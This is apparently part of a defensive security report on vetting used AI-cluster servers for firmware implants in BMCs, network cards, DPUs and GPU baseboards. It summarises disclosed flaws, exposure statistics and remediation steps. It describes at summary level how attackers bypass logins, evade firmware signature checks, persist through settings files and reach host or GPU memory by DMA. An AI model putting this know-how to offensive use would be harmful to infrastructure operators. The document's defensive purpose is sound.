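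The result was 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories to eight vendors. Moore rates nine findings critical and 14 high. Twenty of the 123 concern Lantronix and Eaton, which make console and power equipment, and most of the 123 can be exploited only with a valid login. The pre-login attacks consist of four chains of flaws in three vendors' software. runZero, the company Moore co-founded, lists the affected implementations as OpenBMC, Supermicro IPMI, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C HDM and Fujitsu. It is withholding details of individual flaws until their disclosure periods end.

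Moore breaks an attack into five steps: opening a session without a password, gaining administrator rights, running code on the BMC, changing its firmware, and reaching the host. He sums up the overall result as administrator or root access to the BMC for many products, with firmware harder and the host harder still. The vendors differ considerably:

- **HPE iLO 4.** Moore ran code on a physical controller without logging in. From there he describes control of the host as trivial, because HPE's own channel and driver give access to host memory.
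- **Supermicro.** He found ways past the login and from low privileges to administrator, and ran code on the BMC through a settings-restore function. An administrator can control what the host boots. Taking over the host's memory directly was "very close" on the ASPEED chips but not complete.
- **OpenBMC.** A flaw in the IPMI login lets an attacker sign in as any user, because the software falls back on a default key in its own code instead of the user's password. Another raises a low-privilege session to administrator.
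- **NVIDIA BlueField-3.** The BMC on this data processing unit uses OpenBMC code, and Moore includes it in his charts as a separate product. He tested hardware from only two vendors, and the physical results he describes are for HPE and Supermicro, so the BlueField-3 result probably rests on emulation or the shared code.
- **Dell iDRAC 10.** Moore ran this firmware in an emulator that he estimates at 90% of the real hardware. Dell had twelve findings, the joint highest number, but the public slides give few details of how they combine.

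The OpenBMC flaws matter most for recent AI servers. Singh's paper describes NVIDIA's BMC distribution as derived from OpenBMC, and Kerner lists Supermicro's newest generation and several large cloud companies among OpenBMC's users. On 15 September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, runZero, 2026) disclosed the authentication and privilege flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software. An operator needs the server's manufacturer to confirm whether its build includes that software and which release contains the fix. A version number from the OpenBMC project is not enough, because manufacturers maintain their own copies.

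#### A change that survives a reset

CVE-2026-65221 undermines the usual way to clean a BMC. Many BMCs can save their settings to a file and reload them later. An affected BMC accepts an unsigned settings file, which can place a script where the BMC will run it with full privileges at every start. The BMC calculates a checksum over the file but ignores the result.

Moore demonstrated this on about four generations of one vendor's hardware. His Black Hat slides don't name the vendor, but the matching commands in his scanning tool carry Supermicro's initials. On an affected BMC, the script would survive a factory reset, and a version check would miss it because the attack does not change the firmware. A hash of the firmware might also miss it if the hash covers only the program. Moore rates the flaw as medium, presumably because an attacker needs administrator access first. It matters more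 to someone accepting a used server, because the previous operator had that access.

### How many BMCs are exposed

Press reports give different numbers for the same research. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports 86,000 BMCs on the internet and 120,000 internal devices, and Kerner reports about 51,000 internet devices that answer IPMI. Moore's Black Hat slides compare a scan of the public internet with a sample of devices on corporate networks:

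| Measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-management devices of all kinds | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Devices that answer IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Devices that reveal a password hash | 23,288 | 61,817 |
| Open without a password, by earlier methods | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a password, with the new findings | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

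Other slides in the same deck use a different internet population of 126,151, of which 83,659 are BMCs and 40,634 answer IPMI. The DEF CON deck also counts default and weak passwords and puts the rise at 8% to 21% on the internet and 12% to 30% internally. The internet percentages are too low for real devices, since about 22% of the population is decoys that security researchers and companies set up to attract attackers. If a similar share applies to the table, removing the decoys raises 22.9% to roughly 29%, almost the same as the internal figure.

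The password-hash row reflects a flaw in the IPMI 2.0 standard. During login, the BMC sends the client a code calculated from the account's password before the client has authenticated. Anyone who receives the code can test password guesses on their own computer without contacting the BMC again, so it records no failed logins. The problem has been public since 2013 as CVE-2013-4786, and no patch exists because the standard requires this behaviour.

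Lava, an Israeli security company, counted 36,872 BMCs on the internet in May 2026 using Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Two-thirds of them, 24,650, gave out an IPMI password hash before login. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that Lava could match more than 30% of the hashes to common passwords or predictable factory formats. The affected machines included recent Supermicro and HPE servers at companies that rent out GPUs.

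A unique factory password may offer little protection. Supermicro's consists of ten capital letters on a sticker, and eight GPUs could try every combination in about an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Lava recovered two of these passwords from current servers at an American GPU provider and then stopped. Updating the firmware doesn't change the password. Moore found 694 iLO controllers still using their factory password, and 269 of them ran the last firmware that HPE released for that generation.

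For a sealed cluster, the counts mainly help estimate what may have happened to a BMC beforehand. The internal sample also suggests that an intruder who compromises one server in the cluster may be able to reach every other BMC.

### Supermicro's repeated signature failures

An attacker with administrator access to a BMC usually has to get past its firmware check to install a lasting implant in the firmware. Supermicro's check has had several flaws. The first, CVE-2024-10237, let an attacker alter a firmware image and still have the BMC accept its signature. NVIDIA researchers found it, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025.

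The BMC used a table in the uploaded image to determine which parts the signature covered, so an attacker who changed the table could keep altered code out of the signature check. Supermicro's fix restricted what the table could contain. In September 2025, the firmware security company Binarly reported a way around the fix, CVE-2025-7937. It also reported a related flaw on another board, CVE-2025-6198, which it found could bypass the BMC's root of trust as well. According to a further report in January 2026, the fixes for these flaws were incomplete.

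These attacks need administrator access to the BMC, but a previous operator had it, and the flaws discussed above give it to others. On an affected board, neither an accepted update nor a passed start-up check proves that the firmware is genuine. The operator should get a written answer from Supermicro that covers the exact board and names a release later than the January 2026 report. An update made through the old firmware does not prove that the BMC is clean.

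Other manufacturers have similar problems. Moore examined five firmware-update or settings-restore checks from vendors he does not name and concluded that none established that a file was authentic. One read its verification key from a file that an attacker could replace. Another relied on a simple checksum, which detects accidental damage but not tampering.

### What to check and switch off

The steps below start with the network so that the BMC can't communicate with anything important while the operator works on it. Their order draws on Moore's and NVIDIA's advice.

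1. Connect only the dedicated management port, to a network with nothing else on it. Check at the switch that the BMC's hardware address does not also appear on the host's network ports, which would mean that it shares one of them. In the finished cluster, give each BMC its own network segment if possible, because many of the new flaws work from any machine on the same segment.
2. Install the manufacturer's current firmware, using the option that forces a rewrite, and write the second copy too. Then do a factory reset and remove mains power.
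3. Replace the factory username as well as the password, and use different values on every server. An unusual username makes it harder to request a hash. Long random passwords matter more, because IPMI forces the BMC to store its passwords in a recoverable form, and on some Supermicro models one key, identical across the product line, decrypts them all.
4. Compare the list of accounts with the expected one, including those for SNMP, an older monitoring protocol. On one Huawei controller, Moore found a built-in SNMP key with administrator rights that stayed in place after a password reset.
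5. Switch off IPMI over the network and use Redfish. Confirm it by scanning UDP port 623 from another machine. runZero's free scanner, OOBscan, checks for many of the known flaws, but the same tool can also exploit some of them, so the operator should control who runs it and with which options.
6. Close the host's channel to the BMC. The setting on the BMC is the one that counts, since an intruder with root access can reload a driver that an administrator has blocked on the host. Closing the channel also disables local management tools and some update methods.
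7. Set a password on the host's boot settings, turn on secure boot and the IOMMU, and encrypt the system disk. NVIDIA's team found an unencrypted disk that contained old firmware files, which helped them analyse the BMC.
8. Install a new certificate for the BMC's web interface. Moore found 13,669 devices using a certificate whose private key is available in public firmware, so another device on the network could impersonate them.

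The systems that manage BMCs need checking as well. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (July 2026) described a flaw in Ironic, software that installs operating systems on physical servers. A user with permission only to deploy a server could send raw commands to its BMC. Where customers or researchers deploy their own machines, such a flaw gives them the access that the steps above try to remove. The operator should know whether earlier users had that ability, because in the 2019 Cloudborne case, changes to a cloud server's BMC could outlast one customer and affect the next.

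### Which signs of compromise to trust

The BMC produces most of the evidence about itself, and iLOBleed showed how far an implant can falsify it.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware version, update messages and logs | The BMC | Little. iLOBleed falsified all of them. |
| An update that the BMC accepts as signed | The BMC | Little on boards with a known signature flaw |
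| Lists of accounts and settings | The BMC | They can expose a careless intruder. A clean list proves nothing. |
| A page or feature that doesn't match the stated version | The BMC | A strong warning if it persists after a forced update and a cold power cycle |
| Unexplained changes to the host's boot order, secure boot or start-up options | The host | A reason to investigate both the BMC and the boot firmware |
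| Unexpected network connections | The switch | Strong evidence, because the BMC can't edit the switch's records. Silence proves little. |
| Firmware hashes signed by a separate root of trust | Another chip | Good evidence for the parts it measures, which may exclude the settings |
| Contents of the flash chip, read with external equipment | A separate reader | The best evidence, if the operator has a reference image and examines the settings area too |

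NVIDIA advises operators to watch for changes in BMC firmware, configuration and login behaviour. Logs of these changes are more useful when another machine stores them, since an intruder who later takes over the BMC can't delete what it has already sent. Logging should begin when the server first receives power, before it joins the cluster.

A suspect BMC is easier to replace than to clean. On the DGX B300, it sits on its own module, so the operator can replace the module and keep the old one for examination. The replacement needs the same checks as the original, and so does the host's boot firmware, because the old BMC could write to it. If the BMC is soldered to the motherboard, the operator has to either rewrite its flash externally or replace the whole board.

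## Checking network cards and DPUs

An implant in a network card could read or alter the host's data without changing any file on its disk. Network cards and DPUs need separate checks because an intruder can hide in different places on each, and an operator can inspect more of one than the other.

A ConnectX NIC is a closed microcontroller. NVIDIA supplies its firmware as a signed binary, and the operator cannot log in, list running programs or search a disk. To persist on the card, an attacker has to get code past the signature check or find a card on which the check is off. The operator can read little from the card beyond a version number and some security settings, all of which come from the firmware being checked.

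A BlueField DPU is a small Linux server. An intruder with administrator rights on it can add an account or a start-up service, because secure boot does not normally check every file on the card's disk. The DPU has its own network addresses, so firewall rules written for the host may not cover it. It also has its own BMC, which Moore lists among the products affected by his findings. But the operator can also log in, examine the files and reinstall the system. The DPU contains a network controller with closed firmware, so it needs the NIC checks too.

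### What a hostile card can reach in memory

To receive a packet, the host's driver sets aside a buffer and writes its address in a list that the card can read. The card copies the packet to that address by DMA. If nothing checks the addresses the card uses, a card with altered firmware can ignore the list and read or change anything in host memory, including passwords, encryption keys and the operating system's code.

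The operating system gives each device a table of permitted addresses, and the IOMMU rejects any memory request for an address not in the table. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell et al., 2019) describes two gaps in this protection. An entry covers a page of at least four kilobytes, so the card can also reach whatever else is on that page. An entry may stay valid for a while after the operating system has reused the memory for something else.

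The researchers built a fake network card from a programmable chip that ran a software model of an Intel card. The host's normal driver accepted it, and they could make it misbehave at will. Their threat model includes a network card whose firmware is altered in the factory or supply chain before it is installed in a server. An operator of an AI cluster has to consider this case.

With the IOMMU on, the results varied by operating system. Watson (2025), who co-wrote the paper, summarises them in a set of lecture slides titled *Thunderclap*. macOS gave all devices one shared IOMMU table, so the card could read all the machine's network traffic, and the team obtained a root command line. FreeBSD gave each device its own table but was vulnerable to the same attack. Linux blocked that attack by keeping packets and their control data on separate pages, but the card could still read messages between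 local programs, including the kind of traffic the SSH login agent uses.

The IOMMU could also be bypassed completely on Linux. PCIe address translation services (ATS) let a device store address translations and mark its requests as already translated. The fake card advertised support for ATS, Linux enabled it, and the IOMMU then let the card's requests through to any address.

#### What has changed since 2019

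Most of the fixes are for external devices. Microsoft turned on the IOMMU for Thunderbolt devices only. Intel did the same for Thunderbolt in Linux 5.0 and disabled ATS. Lu (2019) posted nine patches that add bounce buffers to Linux's driver for Intel IOMMUs. These buffers are separate pages that hold a copy of the data, so the device cannot access what was next to the original. Linux now uses them for devices it marks as untrusted, generally those on external ports. According to Watson, Thunderbolt devices are now less trusted than internal ones. A network card inside a server may therefore receive none of this extra protection.

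Server settings can weaken the protection further. In Linux's pass-through mode, the IOMMU is on but lets a device reach all of host memory. Administrators of fast servers often choose this mode because checking each request takes time. Some also enable ATS for speed.

| What the card could attack | IOMMU off or in pass-through mode | IOMMU on and checking the card |
|---|---|---|
| Packets passing through the card | It can read, alter or drop them | The same |
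| Host memory | All of it | Open buffers and whatever shares their pages; possibly all of it if ATS is on |
| The host's network driver | Malformed data could trigger a bug | The same |
| GPUs and other devices | Reachable where PCIe switches pass requests directly | Often the same, because these requests may never reach the IOMMU |

The driver row has a precedent in phones. In 2017, Google's Project Zero team ran code on phones' Wi-Fi chips and used it to take over the phones. Many Android phones did not use their IOMMU. iPhones did, so the team exploited a timing flaw in how the driver shared memory with the chip.

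The last row matters most in an AI server. *What if you can't trust your network card?*, a 2011 paper by Duflot, Perez and Morin from the French security agency ANSSI, warned that an IOMMU might not protect other devices from a hostile card. AI servers are designed to let network cards and GPUs exchange data directly, so a hostile NIC could probably reach GPU memory, which holds model weights during training, whatever the host's IOMMU setting.

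On a running Linux host, an operator can check the IOMMU mode of each device group in its `type` file under `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups/`. The value `identity` means pass-through, and values beginning with `DMA` mean that the IOMMU is translating addresses. The command `lspci -vvv`, run as root, shows whether ATS is on for each card. These checks don't cover the first seconds of start-up, when the IOMMU may still be off, and a compromised host could falsify the results.

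### Laboratory work on older cards

Most of the published work on implants in network cards dates from 2008 to 2011 and concerns Broadcom's NetXtreme, a common card in office computers of the time. In 2010, Duflot, Perez and colleagues showed in *Can you still trust your network card?* that an attacker could run code on this card over the network without a password. The flaw, CVE-2010-0104, was in a remote management function called ASF, which answers network requests even when the computer's operating system is down.

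From the card, the team could inspect every packet and send power commands to the computer. They also used DMA to write a backdoor into a running Linux system. They said it might also be possible to rewrite the card's firmware, but did not demonstrate this. Broadcom's customers had a patch, and few cards supported ASF, with fewer still having it turned on.

In *Closer to metal*, Delugré (2010) worked out how the same family of cards starts. At every power-on or reset, a read-only program on the card loads firmware from a small rewritable memory chip without checking its signature. An attacker who controls the host could therefore store altered firmware in the chip, and the card would load it after each reset.

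Delugré was also developing a rootkit for the card that would send and receive packets without the operating system's knowledge. At the time of the talk it could write to host memory, but reading was unstable, and its code had to share 48 kilobytes with the stack and incoming packets. According to the abstract for his 2011 talk at Recon, a security conference, the card and its driver have to keep working normally, and nobody had publicly demonstrated such a rootkit before. A lasting implant was difficult but feasible on a card without signature checks. This result does not apply to modern cards that refuse unsigned firmware.

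#### An attempt to detect tampering while the card runs

Duflot, Perez and Morin also tried to catch attacks of this kind. Their 2011 detector, NAVIS, ran on the host and used the card's debugging registers to step the card's processor through one instruction at a time. It checked that each instruction was in a part of memory where code belonged and matched a copy of the firmware recorded at the start. When a function finished, NAVIS also checked that the processor returned to the place that had called it.

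The team ran NAVIS on a Dell laptop. NAVIS raised no false alarms during several days of ordinary internet traffic and caught all three test attacks, but the test was small, since all three used the same flaw, which the team had found earlier. The detector kept one host processor core fully busy, even when the card was idle. Normal traffic still ran at full gigabit speed because this firmware handled only management packets, but the rate for those packets fell from about 11,000 per second to about 250.

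NAVIS worked because the firmware was simple and Broadcom had published much of the card's design. Even so, the team had to build the memory map by hand for that model and firmware version. The method assumed the card was clean at start-up, so it could not show that a card was clean on arrival. It also relied on a trusted operating system protected by an IOMMU, and it would miss an attack that changed only data and not the program's control flow. The firmware in a current NIC is far more complex, and a card that blocks debugging access to keep attackers out also blocks a detector like NAVIS.

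The paper considered a different approach, in which the host has the card compute a checksum of the card's memory. The researchers doubted that this suited network cards, because an altered card could compute the expected checksum from a compressed copy of the genuine firmware or get it from another machine on the network.

### The 2025 and 2026 advisories

The recent flaws are in products AI servers use now. Several involve virtual functions, which let one physical card appear as many. The host's administrator can give each virtual machine or container a virtual function, so it can use the card without going through the host.

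| Flaw | Published | Who can reach it | Severity | Shown to survive a reset? | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23299 | October 2025 | A local user with high privileges | 6.7 | No | 46.1006; long-term branches 35.4554, 39.5050 and 43.3608; ConnectX-4 LX 32.1908 |
| CVE-2025-23350 | July 2026 | A low-privileged user of a virtual function | 9.0 | No | 46.3008; long-term branches 35.8002, 39.8002 and 43.8002 |
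| CVE-2025-23351 | July 2026 | The same | 9.0 | No | The same, plus ConnectX-4 28.4702 and ConnectX-4 LX 32.1908 |
| CVE-2026-65094 | July 2026 | A low-privileged user of a virtual machine | 9.0 | No | Virtio-Net 25.10.6; long-term branches 25.10.2, 24.10.50 and 23.10.23 |

CVE-2025-23299 is a vulnerability in the management interface of ConnectX and BlueField devices. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) covers ConnectX-4 LX, ConnectX-5 to ConnectX-8, BlueField-2 and BlueField-3. The vulnerability's score is moderate because an attacker needs high privileges, but a previous customer who rented the whole machine had those privileges.

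The two July 2026 vulnerabilities are more serious. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), which reproduce NVIDIA's records, report that crafted input to the card's command interface can lead to code execution on the device. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54608* (2026) gives a cloud customer's virtual machine or container as an example source of that input. An attacker confined to one virtual machine could therefore run code on the card that serves the whole server. A bare-metal customer could probably have created a virtual function and tried the same thing.

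CVE-2026-65094 affects Virtio-Net on BlueField-3, software that presents the card to virtual machines as a standard network device. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* (2026) reports that a crafted message lets an attacker write chosen data to a chosen location in memory. NVIDIA found the flaw itself. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) gives the same fixed versions but differs on one affected version, 1.7.21. Operators on the oldest branch should confirm that version with NVIDIA.

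No public source reports attacks using any of these flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026), last modified on 6 October 2026, did not list the flaw as one that CISA knows attackers have used.

#### Running code on a card and staying there

All four records describe code execution, but none describes code that survives a reset. An attacker who exploits a NIC this way starts with code in the card's working memory, which a cold power cycle clears. To persist, the attacker must also write something to the card's flash that the card will accept at the next start. Secure boot should block altered firmware, so a lasting implant would need a further flaw or a card with secure boot off. No published research appears to show an attacker going from code execution to a lasting implant on a current ConnectX card.

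Malicious code on a card can appear persistent when it isn't. Restarting the host may leave the card running on standby power, with the attacker's code still in memory. An attacker who also controls the host can repeat the attack after every restart. Reimaging the host and then removing mains power removes both causes, provided nothing else in the server is compromised.

CVE-2026-65094 is a harder case because Virtio-Net runs on the DPU's Arm cores, beside its Linux system. If the attacker's code gained administrator rights there, it could write itself to the card's disk without bypassing any firmware signature check. The published accounts do not establish that it could gain those rights. An operator who finds that virtual machines used a vulnerable version of Virtio-Net should still reinstall the DPU rather than only update the software.

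### Checking the cards

#### Firmware version

NVIDIA's records omit the first part of the firmware version number, which identifies the card model. ConnectX-7 firmware 28.46.3048 therefore counts as 46.3048, which is later than the fix in 46.3008. The ConnectX-4 fix is listed as 28.4702, where 28 is the firmware branch and not the ConnectX-7 prefix. A higher version number can still lack a fix that a lower one has. As the records are worded, 39.8002 fixes the July flaws, but a card on branch 40 has no fix until it moves to 46.3008.

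A vendor's notice can also be out of date. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026), published in March, lists six ConnectX versions that fix CVE-2025-23299. Four of them are also recent enough to include the July fixes. The other two, for ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 VPI, correspond to 35.4554 and 43.3608, below the July minimums of 35.8002 and 43.8002. A server updated to either version may therefore still have two critical flaws. Dell supplies no BlueField updates and refers its customers to NVIDIA, so installing every Dell package does not update the DPU.

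The operator should record the firmware version after a cold power cycle. A fixed version does not show whether someone used the flaw before the update.

#### Signature state

NVIDIA's `flint` tool lists a card's security attributes, including whether it accepts only signed firmware updates. The operator also needs to know whether secure boot is on, because signed updates alone do not protect against direct writes to the flash chip.

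Both settings can look right on a compromised card, because the card reports them through firmware that an intruder may control, and code running only in memory leaves the signed copy in flash unchanged. A signed measurement from the card's own root of trust is better evidence, if the card supports it. A card sold by a server manufacturer may carry that manufacturer's own version of the firmware, so the reference image has to match the card's exact part number.

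If no virtual machine or container needs direct access to the card, the operator should turn off virtual functions. This stops ordinary users from using the route described in the July ConnectX advisories, though a host administrator could turn the functions back on.

#### Host access to the DPU

An administrator on the host can often install software on a BlueField card, open its console or change its settings. NVIDIA provides a restricted mode that prevents this, and its `mlxprivhost` tool shows whether the mode is on. The operator should run the query on the DPU itself, because the restriction is meant to protect the card from the host.

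This protection has failed before. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2023) describes CVE-2023-25519, a privilege flaw that an attacker could exploit from a restricted host. In 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned about CVE-2025-23256, which let a local attacker change a BlueField's configuration because the card checked permissions incorrectly. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists the fixed versions as 45.1020 for the general branch and 35.4554, 39.5050 and 43.3608 for the long-term branches. The operator should check the firmware version before relying on the mode.

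The restriction limits what the host can do to the DPU, but it does not stop the DPU from reading host memory by DMA. The IOMMU controls that access.

#### Reinstalling the DPU

Reinstalling the DPU removes ordinary Linux malware, and the operator should do it on every used card. The order matters because the host and the DPU can each attack the other:

1. Check the card's BMC and install its current firmware.
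2. Keep the host from starting an operating system, and install the DPU image through the card's BMC. Compare the image's checksum with NVIDIA's on a separate, trusted machine first.
3. Erase both the soldered flash and the solid-state drive. An installer that writes to one of them can leave old files on the other.
4. Update the network controller's firmware, and the second copy of the boot software if the card keeps one.
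5. Restrict the host's access, remove mains power, and then reimage the host with the IOMMU on.

A successful installation does not prove that the card is clean. The installer may run on boot software that was already on the card, and if the image came through a compromised host, the new system may contain an intruder's changes.

After the reinstallation, the operator should record traffic at the switch for each of the server's addresses and ports. A capture on the host could miss packets that the card creates or hides, as Delugré's rootkit was meant to do.

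## Checking GPUs and the GPU baseboard

GPUs hold a model's weights during training, so an implant in one would have direct access to the data an attacker most wants. The disclosed flaws in NVIDIA's GPU firmware are mostly minor. The more serious flaws are in the HMC, the GPU baseboard's management controller, which an attacker could take over from the server's BMC.

### The control processors and their signatures

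*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* identifies three small processors that control security on NVIDIA's H100. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks firmware for the others. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and takes commands from the host's driver. The Secure Processor (SEC2) can erase GPU memory and supports confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's work from whoever runs the host.

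The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, could not inspect the firmware, so they added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepted its messages to the GPU and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Some points remain uncertain, such as which processor handles attestation. An NVIDIA talk assigned it to the FSP, while the patents assign it to SEC2. The design also changes between generations. On the H100, the FSP starts the GSP, but the driver's code suggests that SEC2 can do this from Blackwell on.

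On the H100, the GSP's firmware comes from the host and passes two signature checks:

1. The FSP starts after the GPU's read-only code and, where the board has one, the external root of trust (a Microchip CEC1736 controller) have checked its firmware.
2. The host's driver puts two GSP programs in ordinary host memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first program, with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
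3. The FSP copies the first program into the GPU and checks NVIDIA's signature.
4. The first program runs, copies in the second, much larger one, and checks it too.
5. The GSP starts running the second program.

Because the GPU copies each program before checking it, changing the host's copy afterwards has no effect. A tampered GSP file in the host's system image should therefore fail to load. An older signed file might still load, so comparing the file with a trusted driver package is still worthwhile.

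Less is public about the rest of the GPU and its baseboard:

| Part | Who signs its firmware | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | NVIDIA | Each time the GPU starts |
| GSP | NVIDIA | Each time the driver loads it |
| SEC2 | Probably NVIDIA | During start-up, in a step hidden inside the chip |
| GPU board firmware (VBIOS) | Probably NVIDIA | During start-up, though NVIDIA does not document the exact step |
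| HMC, FPGA, PCIe switch and NVLink switches | Probably NVIDIA | Probably at start-up, by an external root of trust |
| Retimers | Unclear | Unclear |

The DGX H100 inventory above included 15 external roots of trust on the GPU baseboard. That number is consistent with one each for the eight GPUs, the four NVLink switches, the HMC, the FPGA and the PCIe switch, which would leave none for the eight retimers. An altered retimer might be able to read or change traffic between the host and the GPUs, so an operator should ask NVIDIA what checks the retimers' firmware, and when.

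These details apply only to NVIDIA's products. For AMD's Instinct GPUs or a cloud company's own accelerators, the operator needs the manufacturer to explain which processor starts first, whose key it trusts, and whether it rejects old firmware. The manufacturer should also name any part that runs firmware without checking a signature.

#### What the host can do to a GPU

In normal operation, an administrator on the host can read and change the GPU's memory and many of its control registers. An intruder with that access can steal weights from the GPU without installing anything on it.

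Confidential computing turns on a firewall that blocks most of this access. To test it, the IBM and Ohio State team read all 16 megabytes of the H100's register space in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. Only 1,042 did with it on, and 99.78% returned zero. NVIDIA does not publish what most of those 1,042 registers do, so the team asked the company to explain them.

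The mode also encrypts data crossing the PCIe connection, which would limit what a hostile retimer or PCIe switch could learn, but the protection is incomplete. The researchers decoded 1,588 types of command between the driver and the GSP and found that the GPU encrypted their contents but left most of their bookkeeping data readable. An attacker on the host could change some of that data to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The team's test server supported the mode with only one GPU at a time, so anyone planning to use it for training has to confirm that it works across all the GPUs in the job.

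Confidential computing does not remove an implant that is already in the GPU. The GPU can store its confidential computing setting in a small memory chip on its board, so reinstalling the host may not change it. An operator should check the setting on a used server. A change to it takes effect only after the next GPU reset.

### The disclosed flaws

| Flaw | Published | Part | Access needed | Effect |
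|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | March 2025 | HMC on eight-GPU Hopper boards | Administrator on the BMC | Administrator on the HMC, possibly running code |
| CVE-2024-0141 | March 2025 | VBIOS on the same boards | A customer's access to a GPU | Denial of service |
| CVE-2025-23301 | September 2025 | VBIOS on HGX and DGX systems | A low-privileged local user | Unsafe debug access, denial of service |
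| CVE-2025-23337 | September 2025 | HMC on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems | Administrator on the BMC | Administrator on the HMC, possibly running code |
| CVE-2025-33242 | March 2026 | ConnectX-8 microcontroller on B300 systems | Possibly remote | Denial of service, data tampering |

#### From the BMC to the HMC

CVE-2024-0114 is the most important of these for someone checking a used H100 server. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) rates its severity 8.1 and lists code execution, data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results. An attacker needs BMC administrator rights to exploit it, but as with Supermicro's signature flaws, that is a weak barrier on a used server.

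An attacker who controlled the HMC could probably falsify the GPUs' version reports and interfere with their updates, as iLOBleed did on HPE's controller. Installing altered VBIOS on a GPU would be harder, because the GPU's own signature checks should still reject it.

GCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) lists firmware bundles 1.3.0, 1.3.1, 1.3.2, 1.4.0 and 1.5.0 as affected. Updating fixes the flaw but may leave an attacker's earlier changes in place. An attacker who still controls the BMC may also be able to reinstall an affected bundle unless the HMC refuses downgrades.

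NVIDIA disclosed a second flaw of this kind six months later, in newer systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the same route from BMC administrator to HMC administrator on the GB200, GB300 and B300, and the same effects. Two such flaws in successive generations suggest that operators should treat the BMC and the HMC as one security zone. If they find evidence of an intruder in the BMC, they should assume that the HMC needs cleaning too, whatever version it runs.

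#### Debug access and register writes

The GPU firmware flaws are less severe. CVE-2024-0141 lets a customer assigned a GPU write to an unsupported register and put the GPU in a bad state. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025) rates its severity 6.8 and recorded no known exploitation as of 5 March 2025. The flaw could explain a GPU that stops working, but nothing in its description suggests that an attacker could use it to change the VBIOS.

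Manufacturers use debug access to test chips, and it can override a chip's normal restrictions. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) explains that a VBIOS misconfiguration could let an attacker set an unsafe debug level. Tenable rates the flaw 4.2 and lists an estimated chance of about one in 9,000 that attackers will exploit it in the following 30 days. NVIDIA paired it with CVE-2025-23302, which has the same rating and involves a misconfiguration of LS10, apparently the NVLink switch chip.

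Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) also classifies CVE-2025-33242, a microcontroller flaw on the B300, as a case where internal or debug modes can override locks, and rates it low. According to VPN Central's *Critical NVIDIA flaws hit Apex, Triton, NeMo, and Megatron-LM* (2026), the flaw affects versions up to 1.0 and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.4. An operator should look for this microcontroller in the inventory separately from the ConnectX-8 cards' main firmware.

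CVE-2024-0114 similarly exposes internal parts to unsafe debug access, so three of the five flaws in the table involve debug functions that remained reachable on finished products. None is described as letting an attacker install unsigned firmware, but debug access is worth asking about because it can bypass protections that the firmware relies on. This matters most for used GPUs, which may include engineering samples. Manufacturers make these for testing before a product's release, and they may allow debugging that production units block.

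#### Related products

Updates for rack-scale systems have to cover the NVLink switch trays as well as the compute trays. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) includes NVOS, NVIDIA's switch operating system for the GB300, among the products that needed fixes that month.

NVIDIA has also patched serious flaws in the low-level firmware of the DGX Spark, a desktop computer. The UAE Cyber Security Council described CVE-2025-33187, a critical flaw in a component called SROOT that gave privileged users access to protected areas of the chip. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) described a system firmware flaw that could lead to code execution. These flaws do not apply to GPU servers, but they are a reason not to assume NVIDIA's most trusted firmware is free of serious bugs.

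### Has anyone found an implant in a GPU?

None of the advisories above reports a firmware implant in a GPU or its baseboard, or shows altered firmware surviving a reset. When NVIDIA published its September 2025 fixes for DGX, HGX and its networking products, heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported that there were no known attacks. The evidence for implants in GPUs and their baseboards is therefore weaker than for BMCs, where investigators found iLOBleed on real servers.

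The lack of a known case is only limited reassurance, because a GPU's control processors are harder to inspect than a BMC or a DPU. The IBM and Ohio State team had to infer the processors' behaviour from outside. An implant there would be hard to build, but it would also be hard for investigators to find.

To persist in a GPU, an attacker would need to do one of the following:

- find a flaw in the read-only code or the signature check, so that the GPU accepts altered firmware at each start;
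- obtain a key that the GPU trusts;
- store malicious settings or data that signed firmware reads and mishandles every time it starts.

The third route does not require breaking a signature and resembles the settings-file flaw in BMCs. The GPU's InfoROM would be one place to look for such data, since the usual cleaning procedures do not change it. None of the advisories above shows that an attacker can use the InfoROM this way.

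The HMC is a more plausible host for an implant than the GPU, because attackers have had two published routes into it from the BMC. Whether an implant there could survive a reset depends on how strictly the HMC checks its firmware and settings at start-up, which the advisories do not explain.

#### Malware in GPU memory

Malicious code can also run on a GPU without changing the GPU's firmware. The host's driver routinely loads programs into GPU memory, and an intruder on the host can load one too. Researchers have also injected code into GPU programs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* mentions that work among attacks in which the attacker usually shares direct GPU access with the victim.

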